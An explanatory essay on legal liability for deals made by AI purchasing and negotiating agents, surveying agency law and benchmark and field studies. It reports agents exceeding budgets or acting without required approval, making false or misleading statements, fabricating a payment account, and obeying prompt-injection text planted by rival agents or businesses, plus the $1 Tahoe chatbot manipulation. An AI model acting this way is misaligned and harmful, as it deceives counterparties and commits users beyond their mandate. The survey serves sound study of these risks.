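# How far users are liable for deals made by their AI agents

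## Who answers for a deal that software makes

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and acts for someone, such as by bargaining, ordering or paying, without approval of each step. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls those that commit people to payments or contracts "Transactional Agents". Several large companies now offer them. OpenAI has built a checkout into its chatbot, Perplexity has a similar feature for paying users, and Amazon's "Buy For Me" passes a shopper's payment and address details to other merchants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Organisations are also investing heavily in agents that buy, negotiate and approve on their behalf, according to *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* from AAA-ICDR, an American arbitration body. Lawyers disagree about who should bear the loss when such an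 agent makes a bad deal.

### An order for office chairs

Suppose that a small firm tells its agent to buy 20 office chairs for at most €4,000. The going price is €190 each, so the purchase ought to cost about €3,800. It can go wrong in several ways:

- In case 1, the agent orders 200 chairs for €38,000.
- In case 2, the agent orders 20 chairs and wins a discount by citing a rival offer that does not exist.
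- In case 3, the agent places three separate orders of €3,800. Each is under the limit, but together they come to 60 chairs and €11,400.

In cases 1 and 3, the firm pays the market rate for chairs it does not need. It buys 180 of these in case 1, which takes it €34,000 over its limit, and 40 in case 3, which takes it €7,400 over. In case 2, the firm gets what it asked for at a better price, and the supplier, not the firm, has a grievance.

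An agent's mandate is the task and limits that the user sets, here to buy 20 chairs for at most €4,000. A guardrail is a technical or written limit meant to stop an agent from doing certain things, and it may be narrower or looser than the mandate. Anyone at the firm would read €4,000 as the ceiling for the whole purchase, but a payment control that compares each order separately with €4,000 lets all three orders in case 3 through. *The authority problem*, by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, notes that shopping systems can encode a transaction ceiling precisely, but warns that technical permission to make a payment is not the same as authority to make it.

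Researchers who test negotiating agents make similar distinctions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations, adapts duties from American agency law, which governs people who act for others. An agent must not accept terms worse than the user's limit, must ask before it exceeds its authority, and must not make false factual claims on the user's behalf. The benchmark also records how often agents reach agreement, but that rate doesn't measure whether they met these duties, and it would not distinguish between the chair cases, which all end in agreement.

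### The parties, and the one that cannot pay

Four parties may have a stake in the chair deal. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, known in agency law as the principal. The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the deal, here the chair supplier, and may also use an agent. The provider is the company that supplies the user's agent. The platform is the marketplace or payment service that handles the order and the payment.

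One company can fill two of these roles. Amazon provides "Buy For Me" and runs the site where shoppers use it. A provider may also have its own commercial interests. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and pays the higher price because its provider has an arrangement with that seller. The user, who had allowed up to $500, may never learn of the lower price. Larger transactions involve more parties. The contracts scholar David Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, includes the model's developer, the makers of connected tools and the payment processor among those who could be drawn into litigation over a single failed purchase.

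The agent itself is not among the four, because software is not a legal person. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the standard American restatement of agency law, under which a computer cannot be anyone's agent "because it is not a person". Deborah DeMott, who drafted that restatement, takes the same view of today's AI agents, which she regards as tools, according to Eliza Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* in Jotwell. The word "agent" in "AI agent" is therefore a technical label and does not determine legal status.

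In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent who is authorised to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50. A seller who loses money because a human agent lacked authority can also sue that agent. Ordering software has no money and cannot be sued, so the firm, the supplier, the provider or the platform has to bear the full €34,000 overspend in case 1.

### Contract, escape and final loss

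People arguing about AI agents often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether there is a contract and with whom, whether the user can get out of it, and who finally pays.

Whether a contract exists depends largely on attribution, which means treating the agent's action as a particular person's action. If a court attributes the order for 200 chairs to the firm, the firm and the supplier may have a contract for them. Even then, its content may be in doubt. Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* separates the question of whether a party is bound from the question "bound to what?" In case 3, the supplier receives three identical orders from one small customer and might reasonably wonder whether these are three separate orders or one order sent three times.

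Even if a contract exists, a party may have grounds to undo it. In case 1 the firm could plead unilateral mistake, a mistake by one side that may free it from the contract if the other side knew of the error or, in some legal systems, should have known. A supplier that has sold this customer four chairs in ten years would find it harder to deny such knowledge than one that fills orders for 200 every day. In case 2 the supplier wants to undo the contract for misrepresentation. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that English law requires a false statement of fact that induces the contract. The claim of a rival offer meets this test if the supplier cut its price because of it. The supplier must still persuade a court that a sentence the agent generated counts as the firm's statement.

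If the firm has to pay for all 200 chairs, it may have recourse, a claim to recover its loss from someone else, usually the provider. The prospects of such a claim are often poor. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that many AI contracts include wording that customers should not rely on the system's outputs, and that for agents this wording extends to actions. Such disclaimers often free the provider from responsibility for a wrong payment or a mispriced product, even where the customer configured the agent correctly. The chair supplier may have no contract with the provider, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that liability is harder to settle where no contract allocates the risk.

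A ruling that the firm is the buyer does not decide whether the firm ends up poorer, because the provider might give it a refund. Even a generous refund would leave the contract for 200 chairs intact.

### The blank-cheque problem

In *Agentic commerce*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin asks whether people who use AI agents should be treated as having given them a "blank cheque" and held responsible for whatever the agents negotiate. If everything an agent agrees to binds its user, the user takes on obligations whose content and size nobody knows in advance.

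Some lawyers accept that result. *Artificial acceptance*, by the British law firm Cripps, advises that anyone who deploys an AI system for tasks that involve accepting contract terms is bound by the terms it accepts, provided that they are lawful and the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. On that view, the user accepts the risk of using a tool with some autonomy, so the €4,000 limit protects the buying firm only if the software obeys it. The supplier can ignore the limit because it is a setting on the buying firm's own equipment.

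A less specific mandate makes the user's exposure even harder to foresee. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes an agent whose user wants meetings and a speaking slot at Davos. The agent finds contacts, writes to them, negotiates, and commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The chair firm can at least point to the number 20, but the Davos user named no sum and ruled nothing out. The paper still argues that a general request for introductions should not authorise a commitment of that size. An agent can also accept clauses that nobody at the firm reads. Hoffman imagines a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the buyer cover the supplier's losses.

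The opposite rule, which would let users disown any deal they had not wanted, shifts the risk to the counterparty. If the chair firm could cancel any order before delivery by blaming its agent, it would do so whenever the going price fell. After a fall from €190 to €170, it would buy elsewhere and save €20 a chair. If the price instead rose to €210, it would keep the order and get chairs worth €20 more than it paid. The supplier would get €20 a chair less than the contract price in the first case and €20 less than the market price in the second, and nobody would pay it for carrying that risk.

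Riedl and Desai argue that if principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and reject the losses, third parties could not rely on agents, even those that had followed instructions, and would stop dealing with them. Hoffman adds that if "my agent did it" became a reliable defence, users would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more. Honest users would also suffer, because a supplier that cannot trust an agent's order has good reason to refuse it.

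The supplier also cannot easily protect itself, because it sees an order for 200 chairs but not the instruction to buy 20. Mik argues more generally that third parties cannot tell what an agent's instructions were or whether the tool was working correctly. Proving this afterwards is difficult too, and a retailer may carry the cost of a disputed purchase in the meantime, according to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*. Riedl and Desai are not very worried about ordinary errors, since card issuers can often reverse a payment through a chargeback and a credit limit will stop the most expensive orders. But a chargeback in case 1 may leave the supplier to collect 200 chairs, and a credit limit above €38,000 would not stop the order.

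Some positions fall between the two extremes. In the orthodox European view, as Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?* presents it, the agent binds its user only when it acts under a mandate that is valid against third parties. Under a United Nations model law, the answer depends on what each side could reasonably have expected. Contract law already provides a starting point for any such compromise.

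### Agreement by outward appearance

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal of terms by someone who appears to intend to be bound by them once the other side agrees. An acceptance is a final and unqualified agreement to those terms. English courts have traditionally looked for a match between the offer and the acceptance (Stone, 2012).

Courts apply an objective test to decide whether parties have made a contract. Building Law Monthly's *The Ingredients of a Binding Contract* says that in *RTS v Müller* (2010) the UK Supreme Court looked at what the parties had communicated by words or conduct and disregarded what each had privately understood. In the best-known American example, *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm told the court that he had been joking. He lost because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed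 a serious sale.

This test puts the chair firm in a weak starting position. The supplier received an order for 200 chairs at the market price and confirmed it. The parties appeared to agree on 200, and the supplier had no sign that the firm wanted 20. But Hoffman stresses that even in *Lucy*, the person enforcing the deal must actually have believed that the other side meant it. A supplier that had seen an email from the firm's owner asking for 20 chairs would struggle to meet that condition.

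In the farm sale, Zehmer spoke for himself, but in the chair cases nobody at the firm wrote the order. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that contract law has never depended on knowing what anyone actually thinks, and that the decision to deploy a system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, disagrees. He pictures two language models, one offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and the other replying that they have a deal. An onlooker would see an agreement, but Toomey finds no reason for courts to enforce text unconnected to what any person intended. He concludes that outward signs matter only as evidence of real agreement between people.

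Hoffman largely accepts the theory but doubts that it will decide many cases. Courts will usually see people who authorised an agent but not the particular deal, and suppliers who have already shipped the goods, rather than two unattached models trading widgets. In the chair orders, for example, the firm chose to send software to buy chairs, and the supplier may have loaded the lorry before anyone at the firm looked at the order. Toomey's objection is stronger when the final terms have little connection to what a person wanted, as with the Davos sponsorship.

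### What changes with a language model

Machines have made contracts for a long time. Gilbert + Tobin's examples range from the parking machine, whose owner sets the terms in advance, through airline pricing software to share-trading programs that deal with each other at prices no human has seen. In each case, a person wrote the rule that produces the terms. A conventional stock program for the chair firm might order 20 chairs whenever fewer than five remained. Given the same stock figures, it would place the same order every time, and if it ordered 200, someone could inspect the program and find the extra zero.

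A language model contains no such rule for chairs. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, then trains it further to follow instructions and to make some responses more likely than others. The resulting agent turns "buy 20 chairs for at most €4,000" into searches, messages and orders that nobody specified individually. Many systems also pick each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same request can produce different orders on different days. The firm can test the agent to learn roughly how often it goes wrong, but it cannot work out next week's order by inspecting the model, as it could with a stock rule.

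Reconstructing how a bad order happened is also harder. Hoffman distinguishes a record of what the agent did from a trustworthy account of why. Logs can show the instruction, the tools the agent used and the three orders in case 3. The agent's later explanation of why it split the purchase is much less reliable, because the model generates a new answer each time it is asked, and the answers may differ.

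The other difference is that a language model produces statements as well as prices. The stock program can fill in a quantity and a maximum price, but it can tell the supplier about a cheaper competitor only if a programmer has written that sentence for it. A negotiating agent writes its own arguments as it negotiates, and some of them may be hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model generates and presents as fact. Older ordering software therefore rarely raised the problem in Case 2.

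Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Seng and Tan (2021) found the usual contrast between rule-based and "intelligent" software unhelpful and proposed treating both as instruments of their user. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, likewise concludes that existing contract law can deal with unexpected outputs without a special regime. Their argument is strongest on who the parties are, because a less predictable tool is still the firm's tool. It is weaker on whether the outcome is fair, because a firm could have found a fault in its own stock rule by reading it but may have had no fault to find when its agent misreads a clear instruction.

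Fixed controls around the model can restore some predictability, but more in some of the chair cases than in others. A payment system that refuses any order above €4,000 would stop case 1, and one that adds up all orders under the same mandate would stop case 3 after the first €3,800. Neither would catch case 2, where the quantity is right, the price is low and the only fault is a sentence about a competitor.

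## Controlled experiments with negotiating agents

Researchers mostly use simulations to find out how often agents exceed their mandates. The agents bargain with each other or with a scripted opponent. There are also field trials with real goods, but in a simulation the researcher sets the user's limit and can check every deal against it.

### Cars, gadgets and houses on a fixed budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers and sellers haggle over real products. They collected the actual retail prices of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and used the language model GPT-4o to estimate the wholesale cost of each. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer also received a budget it was not allowed to exceed, and the seller received the wholesale cost, which it was not allowed to sell below.

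Nine models played both roles on 50 of these products, each facing every other model and a copy of itself. Every product came up with five different budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596, they work out as follows:

- $32,394 (20% above retail)
- $26,995 (retail)
- $24,296 (halfway between retail and wholesale)
- $21,596 (wholesale)
- $17,277 (20% below wholesale)

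At the lowest budget, no price satisfies both agents' instructions, so the agents should not make a deal. The table shows the share of all negotiations that ended in a forbidden deal.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
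| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are historical. They also depend heavily on the mix of budgets. Buyers overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price, where Qwen2.5-7B did so in about one negotiation in five. GPT-4o-mini closed few deals as a seller. If it also closed few as a buyer, that may partly explain its low overspending rate, because a buyer can overspend only when it agrees to a deal.

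Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. Typically, the seller asked about the budget, the buyer disclosed it, and the seller raised its price towards that figure, which the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this, but the other four models did it to some degree. Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with $21,596 needs a 20% discount to buy the Camry within budget.

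Other negotiations were still going when Zhu and colleagues stopped them after 30 rounds. This often happened with weaker buyer models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, because they kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. Such negotiations waste computing time but don't bind anyone to a deal.

### When the agent should have asked

Many users would want a more detailed mandate than a single budget, one that lets the agent settle small matters alone but has it ask about larger ones. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built such mandates into SovereignNegotiation-Bench. For example, an agent selling a bicycle may accept any offer above one price, must ask its user about offers in a band below that, and must refuse anything under a floor. In 30% of the situations, the simulated user tightens the floor midway, and in 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal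 exists.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Depending on the model, they agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, and revealed the user's limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. Overall, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of duty.

That last figure counts revealing the user's limit as a breach even if the final price is well within the mandate, so it is not the share of unauthorised deals. The counterparty can hardly complain about such a disclosure. The range of 2% to 23% is closer to the question of authority, although it includes the documents. The tasks were feasible, since a simple rule-based program, written with knowledge of how the test worked, succeeded in 92% of scenarios, against 75% for the best model. Liu switched off or reduced the models' step-by-step reasoning,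 which may have made them perform worse than they would in normal use.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including leading commercial ones, in 1,800 negotiations each against a scripted opponent. The strongest models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how well they kept to price limits and other rules.

### How a weaker agent costs its user money

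A user can also lose money even when the agent stays within its limits. Buyer and seller bargain over the range between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest, and an agent that concedes sooner ends up with a price closer to its own user's limit.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on 39 cases that every pairing they compared had completed. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled at an average of $1,423,090. When the weaker GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, the average rose to $1,452,699, about 2% more. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it fell to $1,221,980, about 14% less. The seller's profit must have fallen by more than 14%, because the goods cost the seller the same as before. Expensive properties dominate these dollar averages, so they are a poor guide to the results for phones.

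An extra 2% on the €3,800 price of the 20 office chairs would be about €80. Most users would never find out they had paid it, and the total would still be under the firm's €4,000 limit. The supplier would have said nothing false, and there would be no obvious ground for undoing the contract.

A user's instructions can matter as well as the model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 participants competed by writing instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents completed 180,098 negotiations in a round-robin tournament, including negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers used another model to score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was.

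Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, but when they did, they scored fewer points than colder agents in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents got better prices when they closed a deal but more often failed to reach one. The competition did not measure how often agents broke a limit, so its results can't be used to estimate the rate of unauthorised deals. They do show that part of the difference between a good and a bad bargain comes from the user's choices. Users have less control over the difference between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 if they have to use whatever model a provider supplies.

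### Agents that exploit other agents

One of the entrants that gained most in the competition used prompt injection, planting text in its messages that rival agents treated as instructions to reveal their private bargaining positions. If a rival then offered anything worse than it had revealed, the entrant asked how it was supposed to accept that. Rivals rated the entrant in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which counted against it in the final ranking. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, but language models are designed to follow instructions.

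Liu's tests also included injected instructions, some to hand over identity details and others to accept an offer. Across the 17 models, agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of the negotiations in which the instruction reached them. An acceptance counted only if it needed the user's approval, so the counted acceptances are deals outside the agent's authority that the counterparty brought about.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, where dishonest businesses can compete with honest ones. The agents of up to 100 customers deal with the agents of 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, questions them, receives proposals and pays. The purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement.

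The researchers then gave some businesses manipulative descriptions containing invented awards, made-up reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, or hidden instructions to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to influence, and the hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The invented awards and reviews also brought it extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

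Honest businesses could also benefit from the agents' habits. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, so a fast reply helped a business more than a better price or a better match. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. One small open model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes bought far too much without comparing anything. This result is the closest of these to the order for 200 chairs, but it is based on a reading of seven trials.

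### False and misleading statements

Of these experiments, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used the most recent commercial models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B as buyers and sellers of cheap groceries and household goods. In some rounds, one agent was given both sides' price limits while the other had only a rough range. GPT-5.2 graded the better-informed agent's honesty about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full helpfulness.

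All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one example, a rice seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called this a "fair price". Outright lies were rarer, but an Opus 4.7 seller, for example, claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second grading model, GLM 5.2, classed more statements as lies than GPT-5.2 did. The only human check was by one author, on 20 negotiations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues warn that words such as "lying" are metaphors here and do not imply that a model has intentions.

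These statements did not help the agents that made them get a better price. With all five models, the agent that knew less got the better price, mainly because it opened with a more extreme offer. *PieArena* (2026) found a small advantage for dishonesty in more complex negotiations. Over 3,270 runs, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took about three percentage points more of the available gains. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the difference. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents bidding for work, more than 84% of single-round bids were deceptive even when the instructions did not mention deception. Giving the agents permission to deceive led them to fabricate more but not to win more often.

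When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, solely to increase its own profit, it got better prices and its honesty score fell, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. In one version, the trained seller raised the average price above the most the buyer's user was willing to pay. The buyer's agent, which had no special training, closed these deals at a loss. A provider that trains an agent only to get good prices could unintentionally produce one that misleads people.

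### Promises that agents do not keep

An agent may also agree to something acceptable and then fail to deliver it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* using CT-Bench, a board game for two agents. Each agent must cross a four-by-four grid and give up a chip of the matching colour for every square. One starts with mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. In the main version, they promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, and nothing enforces the promise.

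Six models played copies of themselves on 80 boards. On average, 32% of the promised payments failed, with rates of 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some agents withheld the chips they had promised and others no longer had them, but a supplier waiting for payment would go unpaid in either case.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before play. In one version, a computer program carried out the agreed transfers automatically. In another, the contract was the conversation itself, and a separate model decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and 46% with the plain-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with a plain-language contract made fewer of the further trades they needed,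 and usually cited the contract as the reason.

Automatic enforcement helps only if the contract's terms are worth enforcing. The agents accepted 86% of contracts. In a third version, they traded points instead of chips. On boards that favoured one player, 39% of the contracts in that version gave points to only one side. Most models played each board once per contract type, so small differences between models mean little.

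### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these experiments fall into four kinds, leaving aside broken promises, which concern carrying out a deal rather than making it. The kinds can overlap. The order for 200 chairs, for instance, may begin as a plain error and end as a breach of a limit.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the other side could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error: a slip or a poor choice | Paying more than the retail price (Zhu and colleagues); always taking the first proposal (Bansal and colleagues) | A seller knows its own list price, but cannot tell that the buyer ignored better offers |
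| Invented fact: a specific claim that is untrue | A false minimum price (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Usually nothing, unless the agent contradicts itself |
| Misleading statement: words that create a false impression without a clear lie | Calling a price "fair" when it is 51% above the seller's minimum (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Very little, though a careful buyer may discount such talk |
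| Breach of a limit: a deal the user had ruled out or wanted to approve | Buying over budget (Zhu and colleagues); accepting without asking (Liu) | Nothing, unless the agent has revealed the limit |

An honest car seller, like the chair supplier, cannot tell when the buyer's agent exceeds its limit. If the Camry buyer has $21,596 and the agent agrees to pay $24,296, the seller sees an ordinary 10% discount. This changes if the agent has disclosed its budget, as some did. Disclosure weakens the user's bargaining position but leaves a record that the seller knew the limit, which could help the user later. A counterparty that planted an instruction in its own message is in an even worse position, because it knows it did so.

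A very low price can also be a sign of a mistake. A buyer who gets the Camry for $17,277 pays 36% less than retail and might suspect one, even without knowing that the seller's cost was $21,596. If the seller had lost less, the price would look to the buyer like the result of successful haggling.

False and misleading statements are difficult to detect because they concern things that only one side knows. An award is easier to check than a private minimum price or an unnamed rival's offer, but only outside the conversation. AI counterparties did not seem especially suspicious. In the grocery negotiations, the less-informed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 on a 0-to-4 trust scale, slightly above the neutral midpoint. When both sides use agents, the messages may go unread by any person until a dispute begins. The transcript will often be the best evidence of what the agent said, though whether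 the user is liable for a false statement is a separate legal question.

### What simulations leave out

Nobody in these experiments lost money, customers or reputation. Most of the negotiations were one-off, so an agent that misled its opponent usually didn't have to deal with it again. A real supplier that expects repeat orders might question a strange purchase that a simulated seller accepts.

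The percentages also don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use, because researchers choose difficult cases on purpose. Zhu and colleagues included budgets at which no proper deal was possible, and Liu's scripted opponent exploited every disclosure more fully than current AI negotiators tend to. A shop where most customers can afford the list price might see very little overspending. But many of the tests also leave out some kinds of error. They fix the goods and leave only the price open, so an agent cannot order 200 chairs instead of 20 or place the same order three times. The models also change quickly, and even Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have since had successors.

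Real users can intervene in their agents' deals, but the experiments provide little evidence of how well they do so. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a budget and full authority, with no person to consult and no payment system to block an excessive order. Liu's simulated user answered every request immediately and consistently. A busy office manager might take two days to reply, or approve everything without reading it. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases, but they did not test whether a person would have caught the agents' mistakes.

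## What deployed agents have done

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let them trade real goods in two trials. Claude ran a small shop in one and bought and sold belongings for staff in the other. Most of the people involved were Anthropic employees, who knew they were dealing with an AI. Evidence involving ordinary customers comes mainly from individual incidents reported in the press.

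### A shop in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first month, in 2025, when it was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in the San Francisco office. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and to avoid ordering much more than the shop could hold. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

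The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and some got items free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

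The agent sold the cubes too cheaply, but it had the power to set prices, so the sales were authorized. The shop bore the loss, and Anthropic doesn't mention trying to get the money back from customers.

The agent also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented on the payment app Venmo. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. It also promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Customers could tell that software cannot deliver goods in person, but the payment account was more dangerous because it looked ordinary. A customer who had sent money there could reasonably have argued that the bill was paid.

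Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic let the agent see what each item had cost and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still couldn't pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about careless selling, but little about how much such an agent would overspend if it could make payments itself.

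Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO" to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks helped more than the supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

One employee proposed a contract to fix the January price of onions, and the supervisor agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the employee $60. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, after a report of shoplifting, the shop agent began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases the agents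 backed down only because another employee happened to read the conversation and object.

Anthropic later let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom. The reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They were looking for weaknesses, which ordinary shoppers may rarely do, so the result shows what a determined customer can achieve.

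### A market for used belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a $100 budget and an agent to trade for them. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could approve or stop a deal, and Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way in the real world.

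Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but only the deals in one version counted. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, and Anthropic does not report anyone refusing to complete a deal.

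One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, because plenty of people want a snowboard. In a real dispute, the buyer would have struggled to get out of the contract by claiming a mistake.

Another agent, while arranging for two employees to share a day out with a dog, falsely said it had replied slowly because it had just moved house. The outing went ahead, and the false excuse did no harm because nobody relied on it in agreeing to anything. A similar invention about the condition of a bicycle for sale could have amounted to misrepresentation.

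In two of the versions that did not count, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus. The same laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus agent selling it and $35 with a Haiku agent. The same buyer got a broken folding bicycle for $65 from an Opus agent and $38 from a Haiku agent. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps were 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents did.

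The employees barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets and asked them to rate the deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance.

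Some of those 11 may have had good reason, since the two agents had bought and sold different things. No one lost money to a stronger agent, because the real market used only Opus. But an ordinary user, who sees one outcome rather than the four these employees could compare, is even less likely to discover that a better agent would have got $65 for the bicycle.

In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to whether an item sold or at what price. Dominant instructions did lead to better prices in the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, but entrants there wrote prompts to win a contest, while the Anthropic staff answered a short interview. If Anthropic's result holds more widely, a user with a weak agent can do little to get better deals except switch to a better model.

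### Offers that businesses regretted

Two of the clearest incidents in which software made an offer its user did not want happened at car dealers. Neither chatbot could hand over a car or a cheque, so both had less power than a purchasing agent, but the dealers still faced the question of whether they had to honour offers made in their name.

The better-known incident was in December 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville in California. Fullpath supplied the dealer's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. As the AI Incident Database recounts, a visitor told the chatbot to end every reply by calling it "a legally binding offer", then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The chatbot agreed and called its reply a legally binding offer, although new Tahoes cost $60,000 or more.

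The dealer switched the chatbot off and never supplied the car. General Motors, which makes the Tahoe, pointed out that dealers choose such tools themselves. The incident is a poor test of liability because the visitor was joking and had dictated the seller's acceptance, and so could hardly claim to have believed that the dealer meant it. Motor1 later tried and failed to buy a Ford Bronco for $1 from other chatbots.

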